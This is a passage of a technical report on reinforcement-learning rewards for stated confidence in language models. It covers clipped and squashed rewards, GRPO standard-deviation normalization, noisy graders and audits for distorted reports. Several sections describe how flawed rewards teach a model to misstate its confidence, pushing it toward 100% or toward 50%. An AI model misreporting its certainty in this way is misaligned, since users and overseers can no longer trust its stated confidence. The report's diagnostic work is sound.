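The same comparison works for other limits. If the Brier penalty is capped at L, where L is at least 0.5, the best report is p itself when p is between 1 − L and L, 0 when p is below that range, and 1 when p is above it. For the log reward, one has to solve for the switching points numerically.

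| Reward | Lowest reward allowed | A wrong answer reaches it at | Best reported as 100% when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.5 | 71% | 0.50 |
| Brier | −0.75 | 87% | 0.75 |
| Brier | −0.9 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Log | −3 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Log | −5 | 99.3% | 0.982 |
| Log | −6.91 | 99.9% | 0.997 |

In every row, the jump begins before the limit affects an honest report. With log rewards cut off at −3, a model that is 90% sure and says so earns −2.30 for a wrong answer, which is above the cutoff. But it earns more on average by stating 100%, because a wrong answer then earns −3, only slightly less. A developer who checked only whether honest reports ever hit the limit would miss this problem.

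Clipping log rewards at −1 would be worse, because the best report would then be 0% or 100% for every p other than 0.5. Rescaling the reward's whole range to between −1 and 1, as in the trivia experiments, does not have this effect.

Adding a correctness bonus does not keep high confidences honest. If the RLCR reward, y − (c − y)², cannot fall below −0.5, stating 100% earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, while honestly reporting p earns p². Stating 100% again earns more when p is between 0.5 and 1. When p is below 0.5, the honest report is still best, because right answers never earn less than 0 and only wrong answers reach the limit. A model that maximized this reward would report its confidence honestly up to 50% and then jump to 100%.

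Capping the highest possible reward has the opposite effect, making the best report less extreme. Suppose a developer caps the Brier reward at −0.04, so that any forecast within 20 percentage points of the outcome earns the maximum reward. Raising c above 80% then adds nothing to the reward for a right answer but increases the penalty for a wrong one. The best report is therefore 80% whenever p is above 80%, and by the same reasoning 20% whenever p is below 20%.

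### How published systems limit the log score

The difference between clipping c and cutting off the penalty can come down to a few characters in a formula. Bani-Harouni and colleagues print their reward as

ln(max(c, 0.001)) for a right answer

ln(min(1 − c, 0.999)) for a wrong one

Both lines keep c from falling below 0.001, but neither keeps it from reaching 1. A wrong answer at a confidence of 10 would therefore earn ln 0, or minus infinity. The paper's text gives limits of 0.001 and 0.999, which would prevent this. Rescaling the rewards to between −1 and 1 also requires a finite minimum, so the training runs presumably limited both ends. Anyone copying the formula would do better to add the missing limit to c itself. Changing the second line to ln(max(1 − c, 0.001)) would remove the infinity but create a cut-off penalty.

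Ye and colleagues use a cut-off of this kind for their log reward, and they say that it is not proper. The reward is ln(max(u, 0.001)), where u is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. They give a counterexample in their appendix. Suppose one outcome has a true probability δ of less than 0.001 and the other has 1 − δ. If the first occurs, the reward is ln 0.001 whether the forecaster gave it a probability of δ or 0. If the second occurs, the reward is slightly higher for stating 100% than for stating 1 − δ. The expected reward is therefore higher for stating 100% than for stating the true probability, by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

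The distortion extends further than the counterexample shows, because stating 100% also gives the highest expected reward when δ is somewhat above the limit, up to about 0.0027. But the gain is tiny for a yes-or-no question. At p = 0.998, stating 100% instead of 99.8% raises the expected reward by 0.0006, which is unlikely to be detectable in a training run.

Small gains can add up when a question has many possible outcomes, and the training questions in this study had 5.5 on average. For example, a question might have eight outcomes, with a favorite at 98.25% and seven long shots at 0.25% each. Reporting 0% for all seven long shots lowers the expected reward by 0.0160 because one of them may occur, but moving their probability to the favorite raises it by 0.0173. The best report is then 100% for the favorite. The main experiments avoid this by using the Brier reward, which needs no limit.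 The log reward appears only in a comparison of normalization methods.

Turtel and colleagues clip the forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 for all their rules, so their rewards remain proper. They note that the clipped log score penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the unclipped score does. Tan and colleagues convert percentages in a way that avoids 0 and 1, and suggest clipping at 1/203 as a general safeguard for their small log term. They compare this clipping to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill described in 1966.

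| Work | What the reward limits | Limits | Best report near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues (prose) | c, for both outcomes | 0.001 and 0.999 | "10" only when p exceeds 0.978 |
| Turtel and colleagues | c, for both outcomes | 0.001 and 0.999 | anything from 99.9% up when p exceeds 0.999 |
| Wu and colleagues (log-like reward) | c, for both outcomes | ε and 1 − ε | anything from 1 − ε up when p exceeds 1 − ε |
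| Tan and colleagues | conversion of percentages | 1/202 and 201/202 | available value just above or below p |
| Ye and colleagues (log reward only) | probability given to the actual outcome | at least 0.001 | 100% when p exceeds 0.997 |

### Squashing the reward

A developer may pass the finished reward through a function h that compresses large values. If h is smooth and always increasing, the effect on a proper reward follows from the slope equation:

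c/(1 − c) = [p/(1 − p)] × h′(reward if right)/h′(reward if wrong)

This is the formula for a person with a nonlinear utility function U, with h in place of U. Reshaping by h doesn't change the best report if the reward takes only two values or if h is a straight line.

Suppose the reward is 1 − (c − y)², which runs from 0 to 1, and h(x) = 1 − e^(−2x). Economists call this exponential utility with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. The curve flattens as the reward rises, so h is concave and pulls reports towards 50%, as risk aversion does. In this case the formula becomes

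ln[c/(1 − c)] + 2(2c − 1) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

At p = 0.9 the solution is about 0.76.

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is another natural choice because its output always lies between −1 and 1. Its effect depends on whether the reward is positive or negative. For positive rewards, tanh flattens as the reward rises, so applying it to 1 − (c − y)² also produces center bias. Applying it to the ordinary Brier reward, −(c − y)², pushes reports toward 0 or 1, because tanh flattens as a negative reward falls and so shrinks the worst penalties the most.

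| True p | Exponential, 1 − squared error | tanh, 1 − squared error | tanh, minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 56% | 63% |
| 70% | 61% | 63% | 76% |
| 80% | 67% | 71% | 87% |
| 90% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

The last column is easiest to understand by comparing reports of 90% and 99%. Without tanh, moving from 90% to 99% raises the penalty for a wrong answer by 0.17. With tanh, the two penalties become 0.67 and 0.75, so the increase is only 0.08, about half as large. A right answer gains 0.01 from the move either way.

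The last two columns use the same function on rewards that differ only by a constant of 1. Adding a constant as the last step does not change the best report, but adding it before a nonlinear step can reverse the direction of the bias. Multiplying the reward before applying tanh can also change the best report. If a developer triples the squared error and then applies tanh to its negative, reports close to 0% or 100% earn a higher expected reward than a report of 50%, even when p is 0.5.

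With a correctness bonus, concave squashing lowers both high and low reports instead of pulling them towards the center. Under the RLCR reward, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every confidence, so the ratio of slopes is below 1 for low reports as well as high ones. Applying the exponential function above to this reward lowers the best report from 90% to 52% and from 30% to 18%. The milder tanh lowers them to 87% and 26%. A developer who saw only the lowered reports might conclude that the model lacked confidence in its answers.

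Exponentiating the log score gives the probability assigned to what happened. If that probability is the reward, the expected reward is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c). This is linear in c, like the score in *REHEARSE*, so the best report is certainty whenever p differs from 0.5. If the reward is the square root of that probability, the odds of the best report are the square of the true odds, so the best report is 84% when p is 70%. If the reward is minus the inverse of that probability, the odds of the best report are the square root of the true odds, so the best report is 75% when p is 90%.

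These incentives are strong enough to matter in training. Under the exponential function at p = 0.9, stating 76% instead of 90% raises the expected reward by about 1.5% of its full range. The same error lowers the expected plain Brier reward by about 2% of its range. A training run long enough to correct ordinary miscalibration could therefore also teach the model the bias.

### Other kinds of clipping

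*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) clips a reward that uses confidence for a different purpose, to improve accuracy. Its confidence, s, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, rather than a stated number. Before clipping, the reward is s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one. Clipping then keeps the reward between 0.8 and 1 for right answers and between −1 and −0.8 for wrong ones.

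Without the clip, training collapsed within a few steps. The model produced only wrong answers, and its confidence ended several orders of magnitude lower than with the clip. Zhang and colleagues blame normalization within groups, which can give a low-confidence wrong answer a positive advantage when most of the group is wrong. But even before normalization, the reward's expected value is s(2p − 1), so the model gains by lowering s whenever p is below one half. With the clip, lowering confidence can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by at most 0.2, while a right answer always scores at least 1.6 more than a wrong one.

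With the clip, Qwen2.5-3B reached 64.3% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.1% for ordinary GRPO. However, the method would not calibrate a written confidence. If a developer replaced s with c, the best report would be 100% whenever p is above 0.5 and any value up to 80% whenever p is below 0.5.

Clipping in PPO and GRPO applies to the ratio between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability when the response was sampled, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* explains. It leaves the reward unchanged. Ye and colleagues set the limits on this ratio at 0.20 below 1 and 0.28 above 1. If the model originally wrote "90" with probability 0.10 and that response has a positive advantage, the update stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.128. If the advantage is negative, the update stops pushing it down at 0.08. The next batch starts from the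 new probability.

Update clipping limits how quickly a report can change, but it doesn't change which report earns the most. A developer has to check it separately from reward clipping, even though the two can use the same number. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set their reward limit at 0.2 "following standard practices", and 0.2 is also used for update clipping.

A system can also clip the forecasts it shows to users. BLF, a forecasting system that Ye and colleagues used as a baseline, restricts its forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 5% and 95%. A user sees 95% whether the model's own estimate was 96% or 99.9%, and changing the reward would not alter that.

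### Comparison with human distortions

Squashing the reward with a concave function has the same effect on the best report as giving a person that function as their utility function, because the best report solves the same equation in both cases. Clipping the penalty is similarly equivalent to an appetite for risk, because someone who cannot lose more than a fixed sum has little reason to avoid a large bet.

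The center bias that Danz and colleagues found under binarized payment has a different cause, because applying a curve to a two-valued prize cannot produce it. A developer could reproduce the bias by using the chance of winning as the reward and then squashing it, but an unaltered proper reward has no feature that would produce it.

People in the Pittsburgh experiments misreported more when they saw the payoffs, but a model can learn to misreport without seeing the reward formula, understanding it or intending to exploit it. Training makes the sampled confidence numbers that earned more reward slightly more likely, and over thousands of questions this can shift the model's reports toward those the clipped or reshaped reward favors, even if the prompt never mentions the reward.

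The curve shows the best report under the reward, but a short training run may move the model only part of the way towards it. Nor does an overconfident model show that the reward's best report was overconfident, because the experiments by Tan and colleagues produced overconfident models with rewards whose best report was honest.

| Change to the reward | Effect on the best report | Human counterpart | Same cause? |
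|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant or multiply by a positive one | None | None for a risk-neutral person | – |
| Double the calibration penalty for wrong answers | Too low everywhere | Loss aversion, when p is high | Partly: people's reports move up when p is low |
| Clip c before scoring | Any report within the end zone is equally good | Careless reports where errors cost almost nothing | Partly: the incentive is absent, not just weak |
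| Log reward on a 0 to 10 scale | "10" only when p exceeds 0.978 | Rounding and avoiding the ends | No: the scale and the clip set the steps |
| Cut off large penalties | Jumps to 0% or 100% | Risk-seeking, or betting with limited losses | Yes |
| Cap the highest reward | Stops short of 0% and 100% | Indifference to earnings above a target | Yes |
| Concave function of 1 − squared error | Pulled toward 50% | Risk aversion under quadratic payment | Yes: the equation is the same |
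| tanh of minus squared error | Pushed toward 0% and 100% | Risk-seeking under quadratic payment | Yes: the equation is the same |
| Concave function of correctness plus Brier | Too low everywhere | Risk aversion in someone who also gains if the event happens | Yes |
| KL penalty | Pulled toward the starting model's habits | Sticking with a familiar number | No: the penalty rewards similarity directly |
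| None, with a binarized prize | Honest | Center bias when people see the chances of winning | No: people hedge or miscalculate |

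## Group normalization and noisy grading

Even a proper reward, implemented exactly, can train a model toward the wrong confidence. GRPO rescales rewards within each group before updating the model, and grading errors change the correctness label y before the reward is computed. A best-report curve computed from the reward formula alone shows neither problem.

### Subtracting the group's average

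In event forecasting, all the responses in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose the group has G responses and response i earns Rᵢ. Its own reward makes up one part in G of the group's average, so

Rᵢ − group average = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − average of the other rewards)

The other rewards do not depend on what response i stated. Averaged over both outcomes, a response that states c therefore gets an advantage of

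(G − 1)/G × [p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) − constant]

where the constant is the same for every c. With eight responses the factor is 7/8. Subtracting the average makes the update slightly smaller but leaves c = p as the best report. Bereket and Leskovec derive this for two outcomes, and Ye and colleagues prove it for any number.

The argument fails if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that subtracting the group's average reward then partly rewards each response for lowering the others' rewards. This could happen if a developer scores c against the group's share of right answers instead of the response's own grade.

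### Dividing by the standard deviation

Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ when it does not. After division, the average advantage is roughly

p f(c)/σ₁ + (1 − p) g(c)/σ₀ − constant

If σ₀ is larger than σ₁, the second term counts for less, as if the event were more likely than it is. The general formula from Ye and colleagues, for any number of outcomes, is

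target for outcome k = [pₖ ÷ (σₖ + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [pⱼ ÷ (σⱼ + ε)]

Here pₖ is the true probability of outcome k, σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula holds for very large groups. The target changes during training because the standard deviations depend on what the model currently reports.

Take the Brier reward with p = 0.7 and reports that cluster near 0.7. A small increase in c raises the reward at a rate of 2(1 − c) = 0.6 if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 2c = 1.4 if it does not. The standard deviations are therefore in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, and the target is

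(0.7 ÷ 0.6) ÷ [(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + (0.3 ÷ 1.4)] = 0.845

An honest model that reports about 70% would be pushed toward 84.5%. A group of just three forecasts shows why.

| Forecast | Event happens | Does not happen | Average at p = 0.7 | Event happens, divided | Does not happen, divided | Average at p = 0.7, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.031 | 0.069 | −0.001 | −1.26 | 1.21 | −0.52 |
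| 70% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.029 | −0.071 | −0.001 | 1.19 | −1.24 | 0.46 |

Before division, a forecast of 75% loses more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does. The larger loss offsets the higher frequency of gains, so 70% does better on average. Division makes the gain and the loss nearly equal, so the average depends mainly on which outcome is more frequent, and 75% has the highest average advantage.

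Switching to another proper rule does not help. For any smooth proper rule with weight function w, the two rates are (1 − c)w(c) and c w(c), so w cancels from their ratio. When reports cluster tightly, the average advantage is close to

(2p − 1) × (c − average c) ÷ (standard deviation of c)

under all of these rules and at any group size. This is the incentive of the improper linear score, which favors a higher report whenever p is above 0.5.

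Division also cancels some deliberate choices in the reward design. For example, doubling every reward and penalty for events that did not happen would change the best confidence to report, but the divided advantages would stay the same apart from the effect of ε.

### Drift toward certainty

With tightly clustered reports, the target under any smooth proper rule satisfies

target odds = [p/(1 − p)] × [c/(1 − c)]

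where c is the current typical report. At p = 0.7 the target odds are always 2.33 times the current odds, so the model never catches up with its target:

| Current reports near | Target |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 96.7% | 98.6% |

Each update moves the reports only part of the way, but always in the same direction, until they reach the end of the scale. If p is below 0.5, the reports drift toward 0% instead. If p is exactly 0.5, the target equals the current reports, so a model that states 80% gets no correction on average.

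The effect is weaker when a model's forecasts vary widely. If they are spread evenly over the scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the target is p. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, which used a true probability of 0.7, GRPO's advantages were close to correct for evenly spread forecasts. They favored overconfidence once the forecasts clustered near the truth, and did so more strongly as the forecasts became more extreme. The pattern was the same with log and Brier rewards.

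Ye and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation makes the target sharper than the truth, and therefore overconfident, when the more probable outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. When the standard deviations follow other patterns, division can instead flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Experiments with and without division

Bereket and Leskovec compared four training algorithms using the log reward. They began with a simulation of 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly drawn probability. The "model" was only a table of adjustable numbers used to select a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category.

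Qwen3-4B was then trained to forecast laboratory results by stating the chance that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The effect was strong in half the cases, and the test used genes whose suppression the model had not seen in training. One of the algorithms, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

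| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, simulation | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every other category. Events in the upper categories happen about 75% of the time on average, 24 points below the forecast, which explains GRPO's ECE. Accuracy, measured as being on the correct side of 50%, hardly differed between algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

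The simulation also rules out update clipping as the cause. When the researchers tightened the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.001, GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 and the other algorithms' stayed below 0.01.

The gene experiment used groups of only four, so the distortion does not require large groups. GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in the run, but the researchers evaluated a version of the model from late in the run to see where training was heading. A developer who stopped training when validation reward peaked would probably have seen a milder distortion.

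Forecasts of news events show a similar pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be correct, but in one case the model described a chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and then wrote 0.000. Removing division also caused some responses to mix languages or contain gibberish. The researchers made this less common by adding penalties for such text when they scaled up training.

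In October 2026, Ye and colleagues ran the largest test. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a dated news archive and give a probability for each possible outcome of an event. They used two rewards, Brier and log, each with and without division, and kept everything else the same within each pair. The table gives results after 39 training steps on 3,188 test forecasts. The Brier score here is the sum of squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

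| Training reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Division worsened both scores under both rewards. In the study's main evaluation, the untrained model scored 0.731 and a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability scored 0.771, so training with division appears to have made the model worse than it was before training.

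Unusable forecasts receive the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the Brier gap in the first pair. Without them, the averages are about 0.714 and 0.672. They make almost no difference in the second pair. On questions where both models gave usable forecasts, division still worsened both scores significantly, while accuracy did not differ significantly. Most of the loss was in reliability rather than resolution, and the models trained with division were more confident. This would be expected if division distorts the stated probabilities without damaging the model's ability to find the most likely outcome. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

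### When each response has its own grade

When a model states confidence in its own answers, each group usually contains both right and wrong responses. GRPO divides all the rewards in such a group by the same number, so a wrong answer keeps its full penalty relative to a right one. The divisor still varies between groups and is smallest when every response gets the same grade.

Suppose eight responses earn the RLCR reward, y − (c − y)², and half of them state 70% and half 80%. If all eight are right, the rewards are 0.91 and 0.96, and the standard deviation is 0.025. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 0.05 into 2. If one response at each confidence is wrong, the standard deviation is 0.65 and the same gap between right responses becomes 0.08, so the push toward higher confidence is 26 times as strong in the group with no errors. If each response has a 0.7 probability of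 being right, only 6% of groups of eight have no errors, but in this example their upward push on confidence outweighs the downward push from all the other groups. At a probability of 0.95, 66% of groups have no errors.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) trains a model to identify emotions in images and state its confidence. With standard GRPO, the model was overconfident, and most of its stated confidences were above 0.9. Removing the division step from group normalization and switching to a log-based reward corrected this, but *EmoCaliber* made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. He and colleagues traced the loss of the threshold signal in their own experiments to the same division step.

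Some developers use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Discarding these groups avoids the magnified updates but changes the sample. With p = 0.95 and groups of eight, about 85% of the remaining responses are right, so without division the best report falls from 95% to about 85%. With p = 0.05, it rises from 5% to about 15%. Because the filter moves reports toward 50%, a developer who wants calibrated confidence should keep these groups and drop the division.

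### Errors in grading

A grader may mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, or accept a wrong answer that resembles the reference. If the grader flips a share e of all grades at random, an answer passes with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

A proper reward favors an honest forecast of the grade, so this is the best report. With e = 0.1 and p = 0.9, it is 0.82. One-sided errors have other effects:

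| True p | 10% of all grades flipped | 10% of right answers marked wrong | 10% of wrong answers marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 70% | 66% | 63% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% | 81% | 91% |
| 99% | 89% | 89% | 99% |

The model's stated confidence accurately forecasts the grade, so the model is not hedging, even though the second column looks like center bias. It would appear perfectly calibrated in a test that used the same grader.

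*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that a classifier trained on a strictly proper loss, with enough data and a flexible model, learns the probabilities of the noisy labels. Under the kind of noise the paper studies, the classifier remains accurate but is not calibrated to the true labels.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the effect in a text classifier trained without reinforcement learning. With clean labels, average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below accuracy. At 10% noise the ECE was 6.4%, slightly better than 7.0% with clean labels, even though the classifier had gone from overconfident to underconfident. The cause is not entirely clear, because the researchers also used noisy labels to adjust the classifier's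 confidence after training, and they ran each noise level only once.

Training for correctness alone tolerates such errors much better. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that under GRPO, noise mainly slows learning as long as the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best test score was 0.892 when the grader made each type of error 5% of the time and 0.869 at 30%. In the formula above, the chance of passing still rises with p, so the best answer remains the best, but the confidence that the model should state changes. A grader that is good enough for training answers may therefore be too noisy for training confidence.

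A developer who knows e can correct the Brier reward for random errors by writing the part that depends on c as 2cy − c² and replacing y with (grade − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.1, a pass counts as 1.125 and a fail as −0.125. These values average to p, so the best report is again p, although individual rewards become noisier. The developer can correct a calibration test in the same way. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that label noise changes the measured accuracy in each bin but not the stated confidence, so an estimate of the average noise rate is enough.

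Neither correction works if the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. If a grader regularly rejects correct answers in an unusual format, the model gets the most reward by stating low confidence in those answers, even if it assigns them a high probability of being correct.

### The starting model, format penalties and short training

A KL penalty pulls reports toward the starting model's, and removing division strengthens that pull relative to the reward. In the three-forecast example, division multiplied the reward signal by about 41 when the event happened and by 17 when it did not, so dropping division while keeping the same KL weight makes the penalty relatively stronger by those factors. A small penalty can still be harmless. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 on the gene task, and their model without division reached an ECE of 0.036.

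Format penalties can also weaken the training signal from forecasts when rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the event happens, seven of eight responses give forecasts near 70%, and one is unreadable and earns −1. The unreadable response raises the standard deviation to about 0.30, roughly twelve times what it would be if all eight were readable. Division then shrinks the differences between the seven forecasts' rewards by the same factor, so the model learns mostly about formatting from this group. This matters little when unreadable responses are rare, as they were for Turtel and colleagues, whose trained models produced them at most 0.27% of the time.

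After short training, a model still states confidence much as it did at the start, even without a KL penalty. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. They prove that the expected update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model writes "60%" once in a hundred responses, 92% of groups of eight responses will not contain it, and those groups give no direct evidence about whether 60% would have received a higher reward.

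During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted between a few common confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They then added a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. It used the model's own responses, but replaced each stated confidence with the average of the response's grade and the model's success rate on that question over 50 attempts. The training set contained the same number of examples for each confidence value. On mathematics, adding this stage before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Outside mathematics, it lowered ECE from 0.31 to 0.18. The stage also lowered average ECE for four other confidence-training methods, without changing their rewards.

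## Testing a trained model for distorted reports

A model may state 76% for answers that are right 90% of the time because it underestimates its accuracy, or because training taught it to write a lower number than its evidence supports. A calibration test on ordinary questions can't distinguish these causes, since nobody knows p for each answer. A developer can distinguish them by working out which report maximizes expected reward, checking that prediction on questions with a known p, and then changing the reward to see whether the reports change accordingly.

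### Computing the best-report curve from the code

The prediction should come from the reward code that will run in training, not from the formula in a paper. For each confidence the model can write, the developer passes two complete replies to the reward function, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The two results replace f(c) and g(c) in the search for the best report at each p from 1% to 99%. The reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness plus Brier, is a good first check of the search because the best report should equal p throughout.

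Suppose instead that the code squashes 1 − (c − y)² with the function 1 − e^(−2x). At p = 0.9 the search gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.838 | 0.639 | 0.818 |
| 76% | 0.848 | 0.570 | 0.820 |
| 90% | 0.862 | 0.316 | 0.807 |
| 100% | 0.865 | 0 | 0.778 |

The best report is 76%. The search should also record the margin, here 0.013, because a tiny margin may have no visible effect in training. This one is large enough to matter, because if a developer scores the same answers at both 76% and 90%, the difference in average reward equals one standard error after about 38 answers.

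Passing whole replies to the reward function tests the parser as well as the formula. If the parser reads "90" as the number 90 and the next line caps confidence at 0.999, every whole percentage from 1% upward earns the same reward. The search would reveal this tie, but checking the formula alone would not. Ties are therefore worth recording, as is the reward for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence, which should never exceed the reward for an honest attempt.

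A search over rewards misses any later changes to them. If the training code divides by the group's standard deviation, the developer has to simulate groups of responses, pass them through the same code, and average the advantage, rather than the reward, for each stated confidence.

### Questions with known probabilities

The simplest test question describes a random draw. Someone has drawn a ball from an urn of 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, and the model has to name its color and then state a confidence, as it usually does in training. The best answer is "red", which is correct with probability p = 0.9. With two colors, the best answer always has a p of at least 0.5, so lower values need more colors. An urn with 30 red balls and 70 balls in 70 other colors gives p = 0.3.

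Danz and colleagues tested people only with multiples of 10%. A test for models should also include values such as 37% and 83%, to check whether the model ever reports a number that isn't round. It should also include values close to 0% and 100%, where clipping has its effects.

These questions may be too easy, because a model can copy the 90 from the prompt without using what it learned about judging its own answers. An honest report is therefore only weak evidence that the model reports honestly on its real task, although a distorted report would be strong evidence of a problem.

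*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder version in which the model has to work out p from a table of past cases. Each row lists up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model estimates the chance of a positive outcome for a new case. When there are no features, the model only has to notice that, say, 45 of 50 outcomes were positive. The researchers used 49 true probabilities from 2% to 98% and shuffled the rows five ways for each.

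With three or five features, p is less clearly defined. The benchmark sets the probability by the number of active features, so two cases with different active features can share one p. But a model could reasonably look only at rows that match the new case exactly. When Sun and colleagues used the exact matches as the truth, the average cost of the models' decisions fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. An auditor could therefore mistake a sensible alternative reading of the table for a distorted report. With no features or one, the two versions of p are identical, so those questions are safer for this test.

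Evidence of stated reliability gives a third kind of question. Suppose red and blue are equally likely, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the ball was red. Then p is 0.8. If a second, independent witness with the same reliability agrees, it rises to

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

Here the model has to combine evidence before it reports, and it may do that badly. *BayesBench* (2026) gives models a classic psychology task in which they see chips drawn one at a time from one of two bags and estimate which bag the chips came from. In a related coin-flipping task, larger models sometimes moved too far toward 0% or 100%. A tester who saw only such questions might mistake a reasoning error for a distortion caused by the reward.

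The starting model and a model trained only for correctness should therefore answer the same questions, so that the tester can isolate the change caused by the confidence reward. The tester should also keep every individual report. Sun and colleagues averaged five reports for each probability, which suited their purpose but could hide bunching, since four reports of 100% and one of 50% average 90%.

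A test should count unreadable replies separately. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, kept only cases in which all sixteen of a model's replies were readable. For Llama 3.1 70B, that left 63% of the cases in one task, the party game Werewolf. If a model tends to produce unreadable replies when it is unsure, the remaining reports will look more confident than the full set.

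### How many questions to ask

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions with p = 0.9, simulates each draw, and compares the average stated confidence with the share of right answers. That share has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021

An average report of 76% is 14 points too low, or 6.6 standard errors, so the test would detect it almost every time. An average of 88% is two points too low, which is less than one standard error and would look like chance. The tester would need about 1,770 questions to detect a two-point gap four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

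Most of that uncertainty comes from randomness in the draws, which the tester can avoid by comparing the reports directly with the known p of 0.9. Only the spread of the reports then matters. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, 200 of them give a standard error of 0.7 points, about the same as 1,770 graded outcomes would give, and a two-point gap is 2.8 standard errors.

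Each report has to come from a separate response with its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. The shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case, so ten probabilities sampled after one piece of reasoning are about as informative as two sampled after separate pieces of reasoning.

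### Slope and intercept in log-odds

Plotting each report against p shows the broad shape. To measure it, one can convert both probabilities to log-odds and fit a line:

ln[c/(1 − c)] = a + b × ln[p/(1 − p)]

An honest model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. With a slope below 1, reports move too little when the evidence changes, and with a slope above 1 they move too much. The intercept shifts all reports up or down, multiplying the odds by eᵃ. Several of the bent rewards produce an exact straight line on this scale:

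| Reward | Slope | Intercept | Report at p = 0.3 | Report at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any strictly proper rule | 1 | 0 | 30% | 90% |
| Minus the inverse of the probability given to the outcome | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 75% |
| Square root of that probability | 2 | 0 | 16% | 99% |
| Brier with the penalty for wrong answers doubled | 1 | −0.69 | 18% | 82% |

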